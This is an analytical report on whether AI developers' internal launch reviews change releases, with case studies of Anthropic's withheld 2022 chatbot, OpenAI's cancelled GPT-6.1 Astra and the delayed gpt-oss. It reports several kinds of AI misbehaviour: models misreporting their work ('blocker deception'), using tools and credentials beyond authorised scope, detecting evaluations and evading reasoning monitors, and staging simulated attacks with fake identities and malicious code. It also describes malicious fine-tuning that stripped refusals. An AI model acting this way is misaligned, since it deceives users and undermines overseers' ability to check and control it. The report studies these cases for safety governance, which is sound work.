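# Evidence that AI launch reviews block, delay or condition releases

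## What is an AI launch review, and what counts as a changed release?

An AI launch review is a developer's internal assessment of whether, and on what terms, it may release a new model or a product built on one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all run such reviews under safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. The reviews are private. Outsiders can read the framework, try the released model and study its system card (the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards), but they rarely learn what the reviewers advised or whether the developer followed that advice.

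People disagree about how useful launch reviews are. A review may keep a dangerous model off the market or force its developer to add safeguards. It may also be a rubber stamp, meaning that the outcome would be the same whatever the evidence. Either kind of review can end with an approved model and a long, careful document.

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and some now serve legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, is the company's official safety document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a public summary of its safety rules under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

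### From finished model to release

A review starts with tests in which staff, sometimes with outside specialists, try to draw out the model's most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons or break into computer networks. They compare the results with thresholds the developer set beforehand. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The company gave its first Critical rating in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

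Testing can start before a model is finished. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff first screen a model with general benchmarks at four points between early training and deployment. If it shows frontier-level ability, they assess it in more depth and score its risk as low, medium, high or critical. If the score is high or critical, they add safeguards and score the model again.

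Developers then have to document all of this. OpenAI's staff prepare one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. The company also promises a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a "Critical Capability Level" needs a safety case, an argument that people outside the project could check, showing how the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Risk Report covers several models at once and must explain whether their benefits justify their risks.

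Someone makes a recommendation based on these papers, someone decides, and in some cases directors review the decision. The decision depends on judgment as well as test results. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Two honest groups could read the same results and disagree about the launch, so it matters a good deal who takes part in the review.

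It also matters which kind of use a review covers. A company can use a model internally, give a few trusted testers access, or make it available to any paying customer, which is a general release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. A model that a review keeps from the public may therefore still be in use inside the company.

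### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

The table gives the formal positions under the frameworks in force in late 2026.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who stands above the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders | OpenAI's leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from other staff and usually from outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
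| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, and external ones where needed | An "appropriate governance function" | Unnamed reviewers, through escalation procedures |
| Microsoft | Staff who write a deployment recommendation | The Executive Officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and the board |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, judges the remaining risk and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership may reject the advice. OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the current framework in April 2025, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported at the time, so readers of the framework could not tell how many members were also responsible for a launch.

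The Safety and Security Committee has more independence and, on paper, more power. At first it could only make recommendations, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman left in September 2024 and the committee's powers grew. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes the committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, as saying it can "request" delays. Kolter would not say whether it had ever halted or modified a release. If leadership can refuse such a request, the committee has much less power than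 it would with the authority to delay a release, but only a real disagreement would show which it has.

As part of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors of its new for-profit corporation must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has scrutinised the restructuring, regards this as the most important concession the two states won, because it forbids directors to consider stockholders' financial interests in those decisions. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the corporation. He is not a director of the corporation, but he may attend its board meetings and see the safety information the board receives.

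Parts of this arrangement may change. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, although it still rated Astra under the existing version in September. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Who does this work matters even if the committee structure stays the same, because the advisory group's review depends on the quality of the tests it reads.

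At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it. They then send their decision and the Risk Report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors and trustees learn of ordinary decisions after they are made. Anthropic has tried to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

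The board and the Trust get a vote only when Anthropic concludes that AI systems such as its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, but argues that its own models add little to the danger already coming from competitors. If this "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, both must approve the Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes that decision and also interprets the policy, so the officer has a large say in whether the argument's role was major enough to require a vote.

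Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. If it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already publicly analysed for risk, it must publish a separate analysis. The policy does not require a board vote on each launch, but at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has also promised to delay development and deployment as needed, but only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

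Google DeepMind's framework does not name its decision-maker, and its governance section is a single paragraph. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the section thin and the whole framework reliant on internal judgment. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives a little more detail. Model launches go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". A separate AGI Futures Council, with members from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on long-term risks and opportunities. As described, the Launch Review forum has the formal power to approve releases, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. The report does not identify the forum's members.

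Google DeepMind and Anthropic also treat competitors' models differently. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may count that as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. This is an ordinary factor in its misuse assessment, but at Anthropic the report goes to the board and the Trust if this reasoning carries enough weight. Google DeepMind's governance function may also waive the full capability assessment for a small, low-risk release to trusted testers.

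Microsoft has the clearest chain of command. Staff send the Executive Officers the model's scores from before and after mitigation, with a recommendation that argues the model now poses low or medium risk, its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and the safeguards and documentation are good enough for deployment. The officers must also be satisfied that staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, an unusual and sensible requirement. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it must pause development and deployment until it can. The policy lets the Executive Officers "or their delegates" sign, so it doesn't specify how senior the signer will be.

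### What a review can lead to

A launch review, or the prospect of one, can end in six ways.

- **Approval unchanged.** The model goes out on the planned date, to the planned users, with the planned safeguards.
- **Approval with conditions.** The developer must make a change or put a safeguard in place before or during the release. It might have to add a misuse classifier, a separate model that detects and stops harmful requests or answers. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are a ready-made package of such conditions.
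- **Delay.** The release happens later than planned.
- **Restricted release.** Only selected users get the model, or only some of its functions become available. Microsoft's framework provides for this as a way to learn how a new capability behaves in use before general release.
- **Refusal, or a block.** The developer decides not to release the finished model in the planned form. It may still use the model internally, or build a different product from it.
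- **Withdrawal by the product team.** The team drops or reworks its proposal before the review body (the group that carries out the review, whether it decides or only advises) has ruled. When the team does so before submitting anything, because it expects an objection, this is anticipatory compliance, and it may leave no trace in the review's records.

These outcomes overlap in practice. Requiring a working classifier before release is a condition, but it is also a delay if the classifier takes a month. A restricted release can become general after a week, or stay restricted indefinitely because nobody is willing to approve the next step.

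### Four questions for any reported case

The same four questions help determine what a case is evidence of, whether a developer announces that it held a model back or a newspaper reports that a developer rushed one out.

A release counts as blocked only if it was planned. Laboratories build many models that they never intend to sell, so an unreleased research prototype isn't necessarily a blocked release. A launch date, a signed customer or a finished product page would show that a release was planned.

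Deciding whether a release changed requires comparing its planned date, users, features and safeguards with those it launched with. A system card's list of safeguards isn't enough to show a change, even if the safeguards are excellent, because the product team may have intended to include them from the start.

*Was safety the reason?* Companies also delay releases because the software has bugs, they lack the chips to serve the expected customers, or a rival has just launched something better. Safety is the most flattering explanation, so a company's claim that it was the reason needs some corroboration. Often several reasons apply at once.

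Executives hold the final decision at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so an executive will sign off on a delay even when the reviewers argued for it. At Anthropic, two company officers are the last step of the review itself. This makes it hard to separate changes caused by a review body from changes an executive decided on alone. A more useful distinction is whether the change came through the process of tests, assessment and recommendation or bypassed it.

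An invented case shows how little of this outsiders can see. A company called Alder plans to release a model on 3 March. On 20 February its testers find that the model will write working attack code for anyone who claims to be a security student. A week later Alder changes the planned release for safety reasons, announcing that the launch will move to 31 March while it strengthens its safeguards.

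Alder's review body may have read the test results and recommended a delay, and the chief executive, who badly wanted to launch, gave way. In that case the review changed the release. Or the chief executive may have seen the results the evening they came in and moved the date herself, and the review body approved the new schedule some days later. Then the review contributed nothing, and a less careful chief executive would have launched on 3 March. Or a tester may have mentioned the problem to the product manager, who asked for four more weeks, knowing what the reviewers would say. In that case the review body never discussed the original date, but the manager would not have moved it if the reviewers had been known to approve everything.

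Alder's announcement would be identical in all three cases, and the system card might be too. To tell the cases apart, an outsider would need dated internal messages showing when the results arrived, when the reviewers first wrote down a view, and who first proposed moving the launch.

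## Has a developer ever held back a finished model for safety?

Developers have held back finished models for safety more than once. In the two clearest cases, Anthropic finished a chatbot in 2022 and kept it from the public for more than half a year, and OpenAI cancelled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, within weeks of its planned launch. Both companies gave safety as the reason, probably truthfully. But the cases are weaker evidence about launch reviews than they seem, because Anthropic had no formal review body in 2022 and the press reports of OpenAI's decision do not name the people who made it.

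### GPT-2 and Google's chatbots

OpenAI held back a finished model for safety before the safety frameworks existed. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

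OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, but people tend to remember only that the model was withheld. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, recalls that OpenAI did not release it because it was too dangerous, but anyone could download the full model nine months after the announcement. GPT-2 also wasn't a product with customers waiting for it. OpenAI was departing from researchers' custom of publishing a trained model along with the paper about it.

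Google held its chatbots back for longer. It described Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in May 2021, but opened neither to the public at the time. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a release. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had refused, saying at least once that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google let small groups try a restricted version of LaMDA in August 2022. It released Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

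In the Google case, some staff wanted a release and managers refused, but safety was not the only reason for caution. In December 2022 Google's leaders told staff that the company had more reputation to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. Google also had a commercial reason not to rush out a product that might replace search. Its resistance ended soon after a competitor succeeded, which suggests that the standards for safety and fairness were only part of the obstacle.

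### Anthropic's chatbot of 2022

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic, then about a year old with roughly fifty employees, had just finished training a chatbot named Claude. According to *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 magazine profile by Perrigo, the model was far more powerful than anything its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen before. Amodei knew that releasing it could bring Anthropic fame and a great deal of money, but he decided against it, and the company kept testing the model internally. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and investors poured money into the industry. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

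In an essay on its approach to safety that same month, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. It said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic had not wanted to be the company that showed the public a large advance, and after ChatGPT came out, releasing Claude was a much smaller one.

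Perrigo reports that in 2024 Amodei explained holding the model back by saying it needed more safety testing and that he feared triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. By 2026 he was talking mostly about the race. On Nikhil Kamath's podcast, as quoted by NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had started the race, Anthropic felt free to release its own model. Amodei thought the delay had "probably" gained the world a few months.

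The three accounts agree about the race, which Anthropic has described consistently since 2023. They differ in how much weight they give to testing, which matters here because launch reviews test models. If Anthropic had been waiting for test results, bad results would have made the wait longer. In Amodei's later account, the wait ended because a competitor acted. None of the accounts describes Anthropic finding a dangerous behaviour in Claude in 2022 and fixing it before March 2023.

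It is also doubtful that Anthropic had planned a release, since the accounts contain no launch date, customer or product page. Amodei turned down an opportunity that most start-ups would have seized, but he did not stop a launch already under way. Without an original plan, there is nothing to compare the eventual release with. On the podcast he called the withheld model "an early version" of Claude, so the model the public received in 2023 may have been somewhat different from the one that impressed the staff in 2022.

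The best evidence that safety was the real reason is how much Anthropic lost by waiting. Perrigo writes that the decision likely cost the company billions of dollars, and Amodei says it probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. But most of that loss became visible only after ChatGPT succeeded, and Amodei could not have known its size in the summer of 2022. A company of fifty people may also have had practical reasons to wait, since a public chatbot needs a lot of computing power and staff to handle complaints. Anthropic also benefited from waiting, because many people in the AI safety community took the decision as a sign that the company put safety above money, and this reputation helped set it apart from larger competitors.

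Nearly everything outsiders know about the episode comes from Anthropic. Amodei, who made the decision, is also the main source on why he made it. Perrigo spent three days at the company's offices and interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees, but the profile cites no document from 2022. It discloses that Salesforce, whose chief executive co-owns the magazine, had invested in Anthropic.

He made the decision without a review body. Anthropic did not publish the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, until September 2023. His decision matches the version of the invented Alder case in which the chief executive moves the date herself. It shows that the head of an AI company can be willing to give up a launch, but it is not evidence that a review can stop one.

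It is harder to say whether anyone else slowed down. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected he had done the right thing, but it was "not totally clear-cut". A race began within months anyway. On the podcast, he said a couple of other companies could already see how powerful these models were, so keeping Claude private hid little from the companies most able to compete with it.

Some critics went further in 2023 and suspected that OpenAI's staff had heard how good Claude was and built ChatGPT partly in response, though the person who offered this guess gave it a probability of only about 30%. Defenders of Anthropic replied that OpenAI was responsible for launching ChatGPT, and that a company adds less to a race by holding a model back than by demonstrating it in public. Both sides may be right. The "few months" can't be checked, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Claude had come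 out first.

Perrigo also reports the broader criticism that Anthropic heightens competition simply by building the most advanced models. Anthropic showed restraint in 2022, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

### How OpenAI came to drop GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 decision involved a much larger company, a product with a launch date and a specific set of failed tests. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an agent that can operate software and carry out long tasks. In its safety overview, OpenAI described the model as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly in respecting security boundaries and staying within its permissions. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October.

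On 28 September the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had scrapped the release of a new model. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), OpenAI had intended to launch the model in the coming days or weeks in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways and was not reliable enough to release safely.

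One was deception. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

Each of these faults makes the other worse. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a customer database. The agent lacks access, so it finds a password in a colleague's files and uses it to finish the job. If it reports what it did, the user can change the password and complain. If it reports only that the update is complete, the user has no reason to check, and the agent may do the same thing again.

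Jain's explanation suggests that the model's faults were connected with its strengths. According to Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Kobie quotes Jain on the same trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Customers pay for an agent that keeps going, because one that gives up at every obstacle is safe but not very useful. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently continued when it should have stopped to ask.

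It isn't clear what standard the model failed. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the Journal did not say which two evaluations had gone badly. The press reports gave no scores and no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had set the pass mark before it ran the tests. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds concern dangerous abilities. Nothing in Jain's published remarks suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra had crossed a new threshold. OpenAI seems to have stopped the model for bad behaviour, which those thresholds do not cover.

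### Who stopped the launch

The evidence that the company had planned a release is much stronger here than in Anthropic's case. OpenAI had a target month, and Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that it could have presented the model at its annual developer conference on 29 September. The 6.1 generation was also a real product line, since OpenAI released a cheaper model from it, GPT-6.1 Sol, at prices listed in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

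The order of events also resembles that of a working review. Researchers tested the model, found problems and raised them, and then the launch stopped. Both the Journal and the Associated Press trace the decision to those researchers.

But the reports don't identify who turned the researchers' concerns into a decision. They mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee, and they don't describe the role of the company's leadership. Jain explained the decision to reporters, but she may not have made it.

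The public facts fit three explanations. The advisory group may have recommended against release and persuaded a reluctant leadership. Altman may have read the results and cancelled the launch before the group met. Or the product team may have withdrawn the model because it expected an unfavorable review. In each case the tests changed the release, which no one can show for Claude in 2022. The public facts don't establish whether the review body also changed it, but OpenAI could settle that by releasing a dated memo.

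### A block or a delay?

News organisations described OpenAI's decision differently. The Journal wrote that the company was "scrapping" the release, and the Associated Press that it was "delaying" it. CBS News suggested a delay in its headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but wrote in the summary below it that OpenAI "has chosen not to release" the model. OpenAI itself was firmer, confirming that it will not release the model, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), a story from the agency AFP, and Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Gangwar called the launch cancelled but added that OpenAI might still release the model later.

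The confusion arises because developers build a model like this in stages. The first stage, usually the most expensive, produces a base model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Further training then shapes how it acts, including how hard it pursues a task and how it reports its work. OpenAI discarded the finished GPT-6.1 Astra but said it would keep the base model and use it for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety failings, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

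OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. The original target was some time in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model sold outside the company. By OpenAI's figures, Newsroom America reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

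By the definition used here, OpenAI blocked GPT-6.1 Astra, because it decided not to release a finished model in the planned form. This delayed the product line by a few weeks. "Block" is the more accurate description if OpenAI substantially reworked the behaviour training for GPT-6.2 Astra, but if it only trained GPT-6.1 Astra for another month, "delay" is more accurate. Finding out which it did would require OpenAI's training records.

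According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which appears to be progress on exceeding scope. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this fault, which it calls "blocker deception". OpenAI released the models anyway, with added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce the omissions.

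In September OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra. The successor it released in November was also less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra on some tests. This is probably because GPT-6.1 Astra had failed on both honesty and scope, perhaps badly, while its successor had one narrower problem, which OpenAI could partly remedy. But without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that the company lowered its standard.

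The November scores may also be somewhat less trustworthy than earlier ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use.

### Was the cancellation a publicity stunt?

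Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of cancelling the launch to excite investors and the public. That suspicion has some basis, because AI executives have often made their products sound more impressive by describing how dangerous they are, and GPT-2 drew far more attention as a model too dangerous to publish than it would have as an ordinary research release.

The timing could support a more political version of the charge. Over the summer, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian health statistics site, and it had just disclosed a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. It confirmed the cancellation the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. OpenAI had good reason to want a story about its restraint, and its head of safety gave the Journal an interview.

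However, Jackson points out that investors were responding badly to news about model safety, and that OpenAI must have noticed. Some users promised to move to Anthropic's models. The cancellation also came the day before the developer conference, the natural place to show a new flagship model.

The content of the announcement is even better evidence. Jain said that the model misreported its own work and used tools without permission. These faults make an agent less appealing to businesses, whereas a boast disguised as a warning would present the model as too powerful. The announcement also undercut OpenAI's claim, made less than four weeks earlier, that the Astra line was getting better at staying within bounds. The cancellation is also consistent with OpenAI's other actions. It had paused some internal work on Astra in August, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*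 (2026) reported, and had halted training of its most advanced models the week before the cancellation.

Still, the sacrifice was smaller than it may have seemed at the time, because GPT-6 Astra was new and remained on sale, and the replacement was ready within two months. Amodei's decision in 2022 was probably a much larger sacrifice for his company. OpenAI may well have chosen how and when to tell the story with Washington in mind, but the evidence that the model failed its tests is good enough that OpenAI probably didn't drop it mainly for publicity.

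### Should a company make this decision alone?

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to drop the model but shouldn't have been the one to decide. Each developer profits from having the best model on the market, so it always has a reason to judge its own model safe enough. Even if OpenAI resists that incentive, other companies don't have to, and Jackson expects those that are behind, such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, to be especially tempted to ignore safety concerns. OpenAI also has a poor record of containing its models, and it seems to have waited weeks before telling Australian officials about the intrusion there. The public has to trust it to fix the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra without another breach. Jackson wants regulation under which governments assess new models and decide whether companies may release them.

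Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, made a similar point to Perrigo in 2024 about the voluntary policies of Anthropic and its competitors. He did not object to companies publishing these policies, but he warned that companies could easily set them aside for profit, and he wanted governments to stop companies from setting their own thresholds.

The most persuasive evidence for this position comes from tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI did release. The UK's AI Security Institute published them on the day the Journal reported the cancellation. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In simulations it invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation,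 which makes the results harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found them concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

OpenAI's own tests had found that the same model was better at staying within its authorised scope. The two sets of tests differ, and both results may be correct. But OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra by comparing it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which an outside body had just found to fall short on much the same behaviour. A government assessor would presumably have agreed with OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, but might well have disagreed with OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

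If a government decided whether to release a model, it could be slow or could approve the model for political reasons. One reader replied to Jackson that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. This is legally wrong, since a regulator can forbid a launch, but a government veto would still depend on the company's testers looking hard for faults and reporting them. OpenAI's researchers found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before outsiders knew there was anything to look for.

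A regulator would probably not have held back Claude in 2022 either. Amodei mainly feared how competitors would react to its release, and a safety test of the model could not have measured that.

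## Have safety checks ever delayed a planned release?

There is fairly good evidence that safety checks have delayed releases at two companies. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests, and in November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had pushed back some launches because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. OpenAI's delay is much better documented, because the company had set a launch week and later published its tests. Delays ought to be the most common sign of a working review, since a company gives up less by delaying a model than by cancelling it, but a company that is late for any reason can say it was being careful.

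### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

OpenAI planned to release the model later named gpt-oss in early summer. On 10 June Altman postponed it to later in the summer. He said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed a bit longer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025). He did not mention safety. A month later, BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* noted that he had never explained what the team had done.

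On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman postponed the open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the team needed more time for safety tests, especially of "high-risk areas", and that Altman did not know how long they would take. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, called the model "phenomenal" but said the standard for an open release was high, adding, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI can't take back a model that people have downloaded. It released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August (Fortune, 2025), about three weeks later than planned.

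### Training a model to be dangerous

Ordinary safety tests, which check whether a model refuses harmful requests, are not much use for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss for misuse and measured how dangerous it became. They call this "malicious fine-tuning".

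OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but couldn't build one from scratch. They trained the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and whatever behavior earns a reward is strengthened. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable.

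The team then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They trained the biology version with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted. They trained the hacking version on 264 security puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges.

OpenAI compared the biology version mainly with o3, which it had already judged to be below its High threshold. The biology version scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below it on the other internal tests. It was good at answering written questions about biological threats but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the biology version did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek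 R1-0528, a leading Chinese open-weight model.

The hacking version improved very little. No model could break into any of five simulated networks without help. Most of the hacking version's failures came from managing its time badly, using tools clumsily or giving up too soon, and more hacking practice did little to fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

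The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. A High rating could have stopped the launch, because OpenAI's usual safeguards for a High model, such as misuse classifiers and account bans, don't work on a model that runs on someone else's computer. Such a rating was plausible, since OpenAI treated another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology that same month.

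The study may have underestimated the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and their hacking examples included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Some scores were also uncertain by several percentage points.

### How waiting helped the case for release

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would be noticeably more dangerous than the most dangerous open-weight models already available. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Two more Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, came out partway through. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss on biology. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss was unlikely to advance the state of the art significantly.

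Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, the day Altman announced the delay, and Alibaba released its model two weeks later. Part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss therefore relied on models that did not exist, or had only just come out, when it postponed the launch. These models made gpt-oss less exceptional, although OpenAI had done nothing to make it safer in the meantime.

Comparing the model with others was legitimate, but the same reasoning could justify a long series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and argue that developers should also consider absolute risk. Open-weight models have since come within a few months of the best closed models in capability but remain far behind on safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

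### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to criticise the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. Together they made 22 recommendations. Agarwal and colleagues report that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered highly urgent.

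Some of these changes made the tests noticeably better. OpenAI added training data on debugging protocols, updated an old virology test and built a new test from 52 protocols that had never appeared online. Twelve PhD scientists took the new test. OpenAI set its threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of their scores, and no model reached it.

One recommendation OpenAI rejected was to drop ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in published protocols, from its thresholds. A reviewer argued that the test represented real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI said that dropping it would leave a major gap. According to METR (2025), o3 had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's three other biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. The test was therefore important in deciding whether a model was High.

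The rejection probably made no difference to the result. OpenAI kept the one test its models were failing, which made a High rating less likely, but the models also fell short on the new test, which OpenAI had built because the reviewers wanted a check on ProtocolQA.

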